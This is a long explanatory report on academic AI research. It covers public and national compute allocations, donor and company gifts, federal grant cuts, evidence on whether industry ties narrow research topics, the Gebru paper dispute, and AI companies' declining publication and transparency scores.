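An older NSF programme, ACCESS, shares time on the country's academic supercomputers. Researchers can get a small allocation quickly for a first project, while larger requests go through competitive review. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027. Time on these national systems is free, but between 2014 and 2023 researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up 71% of users and used about three-quarters of the time.

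Several European countries have bought more hardware. The table shows how long each facility would take to supply the company team's 720,000 GPU-hours if it did nothing else.

| Facility | GPUs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A typical academic's allocation | 4 | 20 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, which opened in 2025 | 5,448 | 5.5 days |
| Swiss AI Initiative, for all Swiss universities | 10,000 | 3 days |
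| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany, which opened in 2025 | about 24,000 | 30 hours |

These times assume that all GPUs are equally fast, though the newer ones at the national facilities are several times faster than an A100. But hundreds of projects share each machine. Isambard-AI could run only five projects of 1,000 GPUs at once, with fewer than 500 GPUs left for everyone else. Public machines of this size can therefore run a large experiment occasionally, but most users still get a small share. It is debatable whether this is the best use of them, since researchers might learn more about how large models work from five big projects, while 500 small ones would train more students.

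Brookings reports that academic requests for GPUs on Canada's national platform had grown 25-fold since 2013 and that the platform could meet only 20% of them in recent years. In 2024 the Canadian government promised C$2 billion for AI compute over five years, for companies as well as researchers. Chinese authorities have approved a national computing network meant to let academics use distant data centres, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of its capacity reaches university laboratories.

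### Gifts from donors and companies

Donors funded $27.0 billion of basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, or 21% of the total, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026*. The federal government funded $63.3 billion, half of the total. These figures cover all fields, and medicine presumably receives much of the money.

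A single gift can change what AI research a university can do. Harvard's Kempner Institute, whose researchers work on attention and the theory of post-training, exists because Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg pledged $500 million over about 15 years through their philanthropy. That is about $33 million a year, close to the whole NSF award for the national AI centre. The gift has paid for salaries, fellowships and a cluster of several hundred GPUs. With 500 GPUs, the 720,000 GPU-hours would take two months instead of 20 years.

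Very few universities receive gifts that large. Allen and Taufer found that median spending on computing research at 146 leading research universities was $6.1 million a year in states that receive special NSF support because they win little federal research money, and $14.9 million in other states. Renting the compute for one 720,000-hour project would cost more than a fifth of the smaller amount.

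Companies give in forms that buy different things:

- IBM agreed in 2017 to spend $240 million over ten years on a joint laboratory with MIT. Money like this pays for people, who work on projects alongside the company's own scientists.
- Amazon offered universities $110 million in 2024, largely as credit for using its Trainium chips. Researchers can train models with it, but only on Amazon's hardware, and they may have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's.
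- OpenAI committed $50 million in 2025 to a group of 15 institutions, in grants, compute and access to its models. Access lets a researcher test how a model answers. It does not normally let her look inside, so it suits studies of behaviour better than studies of mechanism.

Cloud credits cost the company that gives them less than their face value, particularly if the machines would otherwise stand idle, and they get students used to its products. They are still worth having for a group with no other cloud budget. But they expire, whereas a machine that a university owns will usually serve several cohorts of students. Credits also don't pay doctoral students' stipends, so gifts of compute can't replace federal grants.

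### Federal grants since 2025

In the 2025 financial year the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and its success rate fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. Researchers now need to write more than five proposals on average to win a grant, up from about four. The drops in new grants and success rate together imply that applications rose by roughly 9%.

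Allen and Taufer think that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. The agency could also have made fewer grants from the same total by paying several years of each grant at once, without making projects any bigger. Either way, fewer groups got new money that year. Research spending at computing departments that award doctorates supports the idea of concentration. The 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the poorest quarter of departments barely changed.

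Large programmes can also be hard for smaller universities to enter. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science, with about six weeks before the first deadline. A university with a grants office and existing partners can apply in that time, but a professor who teaches four courses and prepares her own budgets probably can't.

The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half for the 2026 financial year. Congress kept it close to its previous level, but laboratories had to plan before they knew this. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, warns that basic research remains exposed to attempts to cut or delay federal money. Its members would lose money from such cuts, but the fall in new grants suggests the worry has some basis. R&D spending in the government's own civilian laboratories fell by 14% in the 2025 financial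 year, while spending in its defence laboratories rose by 16%, according to NCSES (2026).

Oversight of research funding has also become unsettled. Cobb (2026) reported in *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* that the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs the NSF, ten days before the board's main report came out in May 2026.

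*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 American doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the changes to federal science funding began in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points, and satisfaction with having chosen a doctorate fell by 16.

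These are intentions, and people often stay in jobs they say they will leave. Biomedicine also depends on a different agency, the National Institutes of Health, so we can't assume the numbers apply to AI. But the reaction could be stronger in AI. Foreign students on temporary visas earned 61% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to NCSES, and many of them could work in other countries. AI graduates can also find much better-paid work without leaving the country, so a loss of confidence could drive more students out of AI departments than out of biology departments.

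## Whether company ties change what is studied

A professor who is short of grants and GPUs can often get help from a company by accepting its money or taking a part-time post there. She may then do better research because she has more to work with, or different research because the company needs certain results. Both can happen at once, and a simple comparison of company and university papers can't separate the two effects.

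### One researcher with two employers

Yue, whose study traced the history of distillation, built an economic model of this trade-off. A researcher has several ideas for projects, and each has a scientific value $S$ and a value to the firm $F$. At a university she picks the idea with the highest $S$. At a firm she picks the one with the highest $F$, but the firm's data, engineers and compute multiply the scientific value of her work by a factor $R$. The scientific quality of her paper is therefore

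$$Y_{\text{university}} = S_{\text{best for science}} \qquad Y_{\text{firm}} = R \times S_{\text{best for the firm}}$$

Suppose a researcher can either shrink a large network so that it runs on phones or build a model that plans cancer treatment. The phone project has a scientific value of 6 and a value to the firm of 9. The cancer project has a scientific value of 8 and a value to the firm of 3. She chooses the cancer project if she works at the university and the phone project if she works at the firm.

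| Firm's multiplier, $R$ | Paper from the university (cancer) | Paper from the firm (phones) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 9 |

The firm raises the scientific value of her work only if $R$ is above 8/6, or about 1.33. If the phone project were the better science, with a value of 10, both employers would want it and any $R$ above 1 would raise the value of her work. But even in the second row, her work is worth less than it could be, because with the same resources and the freedom to choose her project she could have produced a cancer paper worth 12. The cancer project also goes undone unless somebody else takes it up.

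The model predicts that company involvement will help most among the very best papers, because some projects are good for both science and the firm and get the extra resources without a trade-off. It also predicts larger gains at firms with more resources, and a move towards topics that suit the firm.

To test these predictions, Yue searched a large publication database for AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company affiliation on the same paper. He found 3,965 and collected the papers they published in the years they held both posts, a total of 77,847 entries. He then compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year with company colleagues and with university colleagues. Joelle Pineau, for instance, worked at both McGill University and Facebook. In 2018 she wrote a paper with industry colleagues on deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks by trial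 and error, and wrote with university colleagues about cancer treatment in mice, the ethics of dialogue systems and a smart wheelchair.

At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in five years, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of that gap reflects which researchers work with companies. When Yue compared each researcher's work only with their own other work, and allowed for their university and their co-authors' experience, company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more citations, measured relative to the field average. The range is wide because the result depends on how much weight the statistical method gives to a few very heavily cited papers.

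The results matched the predictions. Papers written entirely with company colleagues were 54% more likely to be in the most-cited 5%, a rise from roughly six papers in 100 to nine. The citation gain was 7% near the bottom of the distribution and 16% near the top. The gain was about 19 percentage points larger at firms whose research output was one standard deviation above the average. Company papers were about half as likely to be in medicine, 74% less likely to be in biochemistry and 10% less likely to be in physics, but more likely to be in computer science and engineering.

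Yue calls the citation gain a conditional correlation and doesn't claim that it is causal. Researchers may take their most promising ideas to a company because it has the right equipment, and companies may hold back some papers. He did find a gain of about 11% among papers by people who had worked together before and so were less likely to have teamed up for one idea.

The result on topics has a different weakness. It shows that companies prefer certain topics, but not that their part-time employees neglect others. Pineau may have done her medical work at McGill because the medical collaborators were there, and she might have written the same number of medical papers without a company job. Full-time moves are better evidence of neglect. Recruits to the six large technology firms cut their work on security and society far more than their work on AI, and researchers' papers tend to become less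 novel after a move.

Yue concludes from this preference that if governments give all AI researchers more compute, they may partly replace money that companies would have spent anyway. He would direct the compute to work that companies are likely to skip, such as AI for medicine and the earth sciences. By the same reasoning, academics who want to test the companies' own products would also have a good claim to it.

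### What companies choose to study

Whether the whole field has narrowed is a larger question. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, went through 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted on the arXiv website by August 2020 and picked out those on AI. Software then sorted the words in the abstracts into more than 500 topics. One of their three measures of variety, the Rao-Stirling index, is

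$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

where $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the work and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. A field that divides its work equally between two topics at a distance of 0.8 scores 0.4. If it puts 90% into one of them, it scores 0.14. An equal division between two similar topics, at a distance of 0.2, scores only 0.1. A field can therefore narrow by crowding into fewer topics or by working on topics that resemble each other.

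On this measure, the variety of AI research rose quickly after 2012, as people tried deep learning on one problem after another, and stopped rising in 2017. A few versions of the analysis show a slight fall after that. The evidence up to 2020 therefore supports a levelling-off, which is milder than the word "narrowing" suggests.

There is better, though not overwhelming, evidence that companies study a narrower range of topics. Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, and those with company authors were less varied on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, search, recommendations, advertising and software for GPUs, while other institutions did more on medical scans, epidemics, law, ethics and older AI methods. But when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each one published, only three of the 12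 estimates on their two main measures were statistically significant at the usual level. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, with MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley appearing near Google and Microsoft.

*Towards Industrial Convergence*, a newer study, reached a similar result. It covers about 9,250 papers with public code in computer vision, language processing, expert systems (programs built on rules from human specialists) and classifiers. In all four areas, purely academic teams covered a wider range of topics, even in samples of equal size. Papers with a company author also combined topics in more conventional ways, and joint teams resembled company teams. One company author may be enough to change a project, but it is just as possible that companies pick academic partners who already work on their topics. Comparing finished papers can't distinguish between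 these explanations.

CSET examined a decade of papers by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the companies often concentrated on very different parts of AI. None of the six, however, seemed to give priority to few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples), federated learning (training a model without gathering everyone's data in one place), simulation, fairness or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). A company with billions of examples has little reason to study few-shot learning. The gaps worried CSET because it thought the United States would need such methods to compete with authoritarian states.

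Some of this neglect did not last. Large language models turned out to be good few-shot learners, and companies, which have their own reasons to find out how the models they sell work, now publish prominent research on interpretability. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, give as examples Anthropic's research on breaking a network's activity into recognisable features and Gemma Scope, a set of tools from Google DeepMind for examining its open models.

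Their study is about a wider subject, responsible AI, by which they mean research on the ethical, social and legal side of the technology. Its first author, Nur Ahmed, also co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on industry's dominance. They compared 680,000 papers by companies that hold AI patents with 5.3 million by 100 leading American universities, all from 2010 to 2022. To find the papers on responsible AI, they used a trained classifier, a list of keywords and a language model. They found:

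- Only 34.5% of the companies that had published on AI had published anything on responsible AI.
- Leading AI companies published less on it than leading universities did, and less than their output in ordinary AI research would suggest. A few matched elite universities.
- Companies covered fewer topics and wrote less about the environment and moral questions.
- Company patents rarely cited research on responsible AI, according to a database of 32 million citations from patents to papers.

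The 34.5% figure reflects less badly on companies than it seems to, because it gives a small firm with one AI paper the same weight as Google, and a firm with one paper can hardly cover ethics too. Patents are also a weak guide to what companies use. A firm that learns from a published study that its face recognition fails on dark-skinned women may fix the problem by collecting better training images, which leaves nothing to patent. The gap between what the leading companies publish on ordinary AI and on responsible AI is stronger evidence, because it compares the same firms with themselves. But those data stop in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and company authorship at the main responsible-AI conferences had been growing fast. The AI Index reported a rise of 71% in a single year.

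### Money for the critics

Companies have a more obvious interest in research about the harm their products do. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of academics with the American tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, cigarette makers paid for independent research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which had spent over $130 million by 1986. Much of the work was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They turned down proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive and looked for studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

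Abdalla and Abdalla read the CVs and web pages of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see how widely technology companies fund academics. They counted 14 companies as Big Tech, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

| Professors whose funding they could establish | Had direct funding from Big Tech | Had any financial tie, including a past job or a student award |
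|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Working on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The percentages leave out the many professors who disclosed too little. The 52% would be 29% if none of them had direct funding and 73% if all of them did. The last column is also easy to misread because it includes professors whose only tie was an internship as a student.

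Professors who wrote about ethics were exactly as likely to have received company funding as AI professors in general, so there is no evidence in the figures that companies were singling out potential critics. The figures do show that a large share of the people who judge AI's effects on society have taken money from the companies that make it.

Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intend to distort research. The tobacco firms' motives came to light only because lawsuits forced them to release documents, and no such documents exist for technology firms. They also concede that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect, because technology has brought large benefits and its harms are harder to trace than a death from smoking. New Statesman (2021) reported that some researchers welcomed the comparison, while academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". In one reply,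 Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google itself had dismissed a nonprofit critic's research because a rival, Oracle, paid for it.

Funding can steer a field without any bad faith. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how a company can support honest researchers whose interests happen to suit it. Suppose 50 academics study how a product's design causes harm and 50 study how careless users cause it. A company gives grants to 20 of the second group, who then hire more students and publish more. Within ten years most work in the field is about users, although no researcher has changed her mind or her results.

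The best evidence of this pattern comes from research on social media, where academics also depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the papers disclosed any such tie. Ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and uncommon in papers on how the platforms behave.

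That is what one would expect if company money shifted researchers' attention from products to users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove it did, and independent researchers may have studied the structure of networks because they could do so with public data. The evidence for a similar effect in AI research is weaker. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, and one spoke of the "gravitational influence" of company money. Such interviews can show how academics perceive the pressure, but not how many projects it changed.

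### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Pressure on critics inside a company is easier to see. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper about large language models with colleagues at Google and elsewhere. In the draft they asked who benefits from such models, who is harmed by them and whether a model can be too big, according to VentureBeat. They also argued that the rush to build ever larger models drew effort away from approaches that need fewer resources. Google was already using a language model in its search engine. Gebru's managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

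Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both sides' emails. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager ordered her to retract it within days. Her own manager could only read her the objections aloud from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written them. She said she answered them in detail and the only reply was the same order to retract.

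Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting. Reviewers then found that it left out relevant work, such as newer research on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. By his account, Gebru made demands, including the names of everyone he and a colleague had consulted, and wrote that she would leave if they were not met.

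They also disagree about how she left. Dean said Google accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had not resigned. According to her account in Data Center Dynamics, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would leave after a suitable interval if Google did not agree. Google cut off her access immediately. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to settle a last date after her holiday. More than 1,400 Google employees protested.

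The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gebru could have warned the policy staff months earlier and still submitted the paper too late. The omissions Dean listed would justify a request for changes better than an order to withdraw, because referees normally ask authors to add relevant work they have overlooked. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on certain subjects.

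Google failed to keep the paper from the public. It was published in 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of large language models, partly because of the dispute. Its outside co-authors were free to publish it whatever Google decided, a protection that a paper written only by employees would not have had. No database records the researchers who quietly drop a subject after seeing a colleague lose her job.

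### Companies or the success of deep learning

Companies have preferences about what is studied, but AI research might have crowded into deep learning without their influence. Deep learning worked better than its rivals on images, speech and text, and scientists tend to move to what works. Klinger and colleagues point out that luck also played a part. Many of the main ideas date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but they became practical only when GPUs, designed for video games, made large networks affordable. As more people then used deep learning, more software and data became available for it, which attracted more users.

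The availability of software and data is hard to treat as a rival to the company explanation, because companies wrote much of the software and paid for much of the data. Both explanations predict that research will crowd into deep learning, so telling them apart requires looking at the details.

The timing favours deep learning as the explanation for the stall in variety. Klinger and colleagues found companies in fewer than a fifth of AI papers, a share that had not grown much in the years when variety stalled, so an increase in company papers can't explain the stall directly. If companies caused it, they did so by changing what academics do, through citations, joint projects or grants. Company papers did receive about twice as many citations as others, 26 on average against 14, but academics cite papers that help them, so this is as much a sign of usefulness as of company influence. Gnewuch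 and Ruas also report that company-funded papers are increasingly insular in the work they cite, but this doesn't show whether other academics follow them.

Research at elite universities could be narrower because they work with companies more than other universities do, or because they would be the first to take up a successful method. Yue's comparison is more helpful because it looks at the same person in the same year. A researcher could use deep learning with either team but still wrote about different subjects with company colleagues, which the method's success can't explain. It therefore seems likely that deep learning drew the field together around one set of methods, and that companies had more influence over which problems people applied them to.

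*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms in pairs of papers and reports that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics has stayed flat since 2022, while computer science has concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. Variety also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, but most of that fall disappeared when the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. Physicists use deep learning too, so the tool alone doesn't narrow a science. But computer science, unlike physics, has deep learning as its subject and large companies at its centre, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

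*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers AI papers posted from 2021 to early 2025 and finds fewer joint papers by companies and universities than expected from their numbers. If companies influence academics' topics mainly through joint projects, those topics should now be moving away from the companies' own. If they are still converging, the technology itself is more likely the cause. The study leaves this question to later work.

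A company grant scheme with more good applicants than money would allow a direct test of whether grants change what academics study. Suppose that 100 academics win a grant and 100 others narrowly miss. Three years later, the share of their work on the company's topics has risen by 10 percentage points among the winners and 8 points among the others. General interest in those topics would then account for 8 points of the winners' increase, and the grant for 2. Even this would understate the company's influence, because all the applicants had already written proposals to suit the company.

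## Whether companies publish less, and what that costs

When companies publish less, studies that count papers understate how much research those companies do. Academics also have fewer results to build on, and outsiders can't check a claim about a company's model without access to the model or the records behind the claim.

Since 2022 the leading American laboratories have become more secretive about how they build their best models, but more open about some other things.

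### Six things a company can share

| What a company releases | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Papers | Learn an idea and judge the evidence for it |
| Code | Run the method themselves |
| Training data | Look for errors and bias, and check whether test questions were in it |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Run, adapt and dissect the model |
| Training details, such as size and compute | Estimate what the model cost and try to build a similar one |
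| Access for outside testers | Examine an unreleased model or internal records, usually under contract |

Companies release almost any combination of model weights, training data and technical detail. Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards but never the text it had trained them on. Its Llama 3 paper of July 2024 ran to about 90 pages and described the data preparation, the hardware and many of the things that went wrong. Meta released Llama 4's weights in April 2025 but published no comparable paper and said much less about training.

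OpenAI publishes far less about how it makes its models than it did in 2020. But since GPT-4 it has let outside groups test early versions before release, and it has widened this practice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The company picks the handful of people who get this access, whereas anyone can read a paper.

### How the large laboratories changed course

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the training datasets with the weight of each. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 included test scores and a long account of safety work, but left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being. This is plausible,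 because knowing a model's size would help a rival estimate how much to spend but would be of almost no use to a fraudster.

Google tightened its rules at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers that February to hold papers back until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the laboratory had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4, and had blocked another that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation.

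These accounts come mostly from unnamed staff, and Google DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year. But a six-month delay would hardly change that number, and it matters because projects on foundation models took a median of about four months in Hao and colleagues' survey. During the delay, an academic could start and finish a project on a question that Google had already answered.

The change went beyond Google and OpenAI. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that leading firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. For a decade, companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing.

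Meta later became less open with its model weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them wasn't its business. A year later, in a letter about "superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new division, without downloadable weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. It now decides case by case whether to release a model's weights.

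Chinese laboratories have become the main source of strong open-weight models. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 with a paper on its training method, and that September published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, which very few developers of large models have done. It did not release the training data. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, in the summer of 2026. Giving away weights helps a company that is trying to catch up gain users and attention that it could not easily get by selling a lesser-known product, so the policy could change if Chinese companies took the lead.

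OpenAI has also reopened in places. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it published a record of how well its successive base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The usual measure of this is the loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

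A record of losses shows how fast a laboratory is improving without showing others how to do the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still used the record to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, which outsiders could previously only have guessed. Mowshowitz (2026) called the release "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post otherwise quite critical of the company.

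Paper counts are consistent with growing secrecy but don't prove it. Companies' share of the most-cited papers has fallen since 2022, which could mean that they are withholding their best results, that the papers they publish are less valuable, or that universities have improved.

### The start-ups that publish nothing

John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, was the first scientist to publicly question why the blood-testing company Theranos, later exposed as a fraud, had published so little. In a July 2026 preprint, he and colleagues asked the same question about AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. A *Science* news story, reprinted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, describes the preprint.

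They identified 317 such companies that had existed between 1998 and 2025. Then they searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or last author. That left 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 had gone through peer review and 688 were preprints. They found:

- More than half of the companies had no qualifying publication at all.
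- Together the companies accounted for about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.
- The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received nearly 40%.
- OpenAI employs roughly 4,500 people, and only eight had written five or more qualifying papers.
- Companies based in China consistently published more than American ones.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected that the study did not track the blog posts and technical reports that many companies now use to announce research on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its best-known work on how language models work internally this way. Ghosh would rather ask whether a company has released enough code, data or weights for others to verify its work and build on it.

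The authorship rule also leaves out some joint work. Most joint papers have a university researcher as first author, and Ioannidis's team would have counted such a paper only if a company researcher was listed last. A start-up whose staff mostly help academics could appear to publish nothing.

The choice of companies also partly explains why the share of AI papers is so small, since Google, Meta and Microsoft are left out because they are not start-ups. According to a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, the ten most-cited firms in the preprint include two makers of self-driving systems, Waymo and Momenta. Many of the other 300 or so presumably sell products based on known methods and have no basic research to publish. Mohamed Abdalla, who compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, told *Science* that advancing science isn't a company's job.

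The study is strong evidence that most AI start-ups add almost nothing to the scientific literature. It is much weaker evidence on whether research laboratories have grown more secretive, because the published figures are totals over many years and OpenAI, the company people most often accuse of secrecy, comes first.

### Scoring disclosure

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score the main developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company says what it pays the workers who label its data. The average score was 37 out of 100 in the first edition of October 2023, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, and 58 six months later. It fell to 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use the models after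 release.

The 18-point fall overstates the change. The researchers introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data, who uses their models and how they monitor them, so the two tests were not the same. They also scored different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entered for the first time, while BigCode, an open research project that had scored highest in 2024, dropped out. The lowest group in 2025 averaged around 15, according to Stanford University (2025). If the three newcomers had all scored 15, the other ten companies would have averaged

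$$\frac{13 \times 40 - 3 \times 15}{10} = 47.5$$

which would put more than a third of the fall down to the newcomers, before allowing for the loss of high scorers or the harder questions.

Some companies did become less transparent. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta also published no paper on Llama 4, which suggests that the new questions don't fully explain the drop. OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquires its data. The documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* says that two of OpenAI's models were trained on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, a description that would fit almost any developer.

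Scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* differ more between companies than between years. IBM came first, and the top group averaged around 75. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the other nine, and received about five times as many points on average on questions about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute. This may be because business customers, such as banks, are more likely than users of free chatbots to insist on knowing where a model's data came from.

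But the index mainly covers products, so IBM's first place does not make it the best source of new ideas about AI. A company could score well without publishing any discoveries, and a laboratory that shares excellent research could lose points for refusing to disclose what data its chatbot was trained on.

### Reasons to withhold and to publish

Companies withhold results mainly because rivals would use them, and patents protect AI research much less well than they protect drugs. Abdalla doubts that anyone pays Google for its patents on the transformer.

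Secrecy probably puts off good scientists, but the benefit of letting them publish has shrunk relative to the possible loss. Suppose 1,000 researchers on $1 million each would accept a quarter less in return for the right to publish, as Stern's biologists did. The laboratory would save $250 million a year. But if a published trick cut 2% from the compute bill of a rival the size of Anthropic (about $17.8 billion a year at the rate of early 2026), the rival would save $356 million a year. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why a laboratory that once published to attract staff might now prefer to pay them more.

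Misuse is the second reason. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. But the models of 2026 can do far more harm, and a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to withhold the weights of the strongest models. Most papers would help a criminal very little, so it is a poor reason to withhold them.

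Some people worry more about AI advancing too quickly than about criminals using published research. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *Science* that research on ever more capable general models is risky whether or not companies publish it. On that view, publishing a better training method does harm because it helps every laboratory build such models faster.

Companies have commercial and safety reasons to withhold many of the same things, which makes it hard to tell the two motives apart. When Anthropic removed material from an outside evaluation of its research in late 2026, it said the aim was to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Either fear of competition or fear of a reckless race could explain that aim. The motives lead to different choices about safety methods, because a company worried mainly about danger should want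 its rivals to copy those methods, down to the practical details.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks AI companies publish too little detail. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that researchers at these companies read one another's papers and safety reports for help with practical problems, but usually don't find enough to use. Publication is the main way competitors learn from each other, because private exchanges between them are socially and legally hard. She accepts that companies will have to keep some trade secrets.

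Publication also exposes mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI's scaling study implied that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and only a little on more text. Two years later DeepMind published experiments suggesting that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained on much more text, beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. Laboratories had been making their models too large, and they learned this because OpenAI had published its analysis and DeepMind published the correction. If DeepMind had kept its finding private, its rivals could have gone on wasting money on oversized models.

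### Whether closed laboratories run short of ideas

Critics sometimes say that a laboratory that stops publishing will run out of new ideas. In Semafor's version of this argument, academic research used to build on company discoveries, and companies then built on that research, so less sharing may slow both.

The record of the closed laboratories doesn't support this. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, 18 months after the GPT-4 report, and its later results in mathematics came from internal models. But a closed laboratory can still read everyone else's papers. Suppose ten laboratories each have ten useful ideas a year, and each can use its own plus any that the others publish.

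| | Ideas available to a closed laboratory | Ideas available to an open laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| All ten publish | – | 100 |
| One closes | 100 | 90 |
| Nine close | 20 | 10 |
| All ten close | 10 | – |

Suppose ten laboratories each publish ten ideas. If one stops publishing, it loses nothing because it can still read the others' work, but each of the others loses access to ten ideas. Every laboratory faces the same choice, and if they all stop, each has only its own ideas, a tenth of what it had. The shortage that critics predict therefore appears only after most laboratories have stopped publishing, and the first to stop will not look any worse off than the rest.

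Real laboratories lose less than this because staff change jobs, universities keep publishing, and Chinese companies release both methods and models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models, a few months after OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it worked. Publishing less also has drawbacks that the table omits, such as losing outsiders who would have found an error or an unexpected use. The claim about running short is wrong for any single laboratory today, but plausible for the whole field if openness keeps falling.

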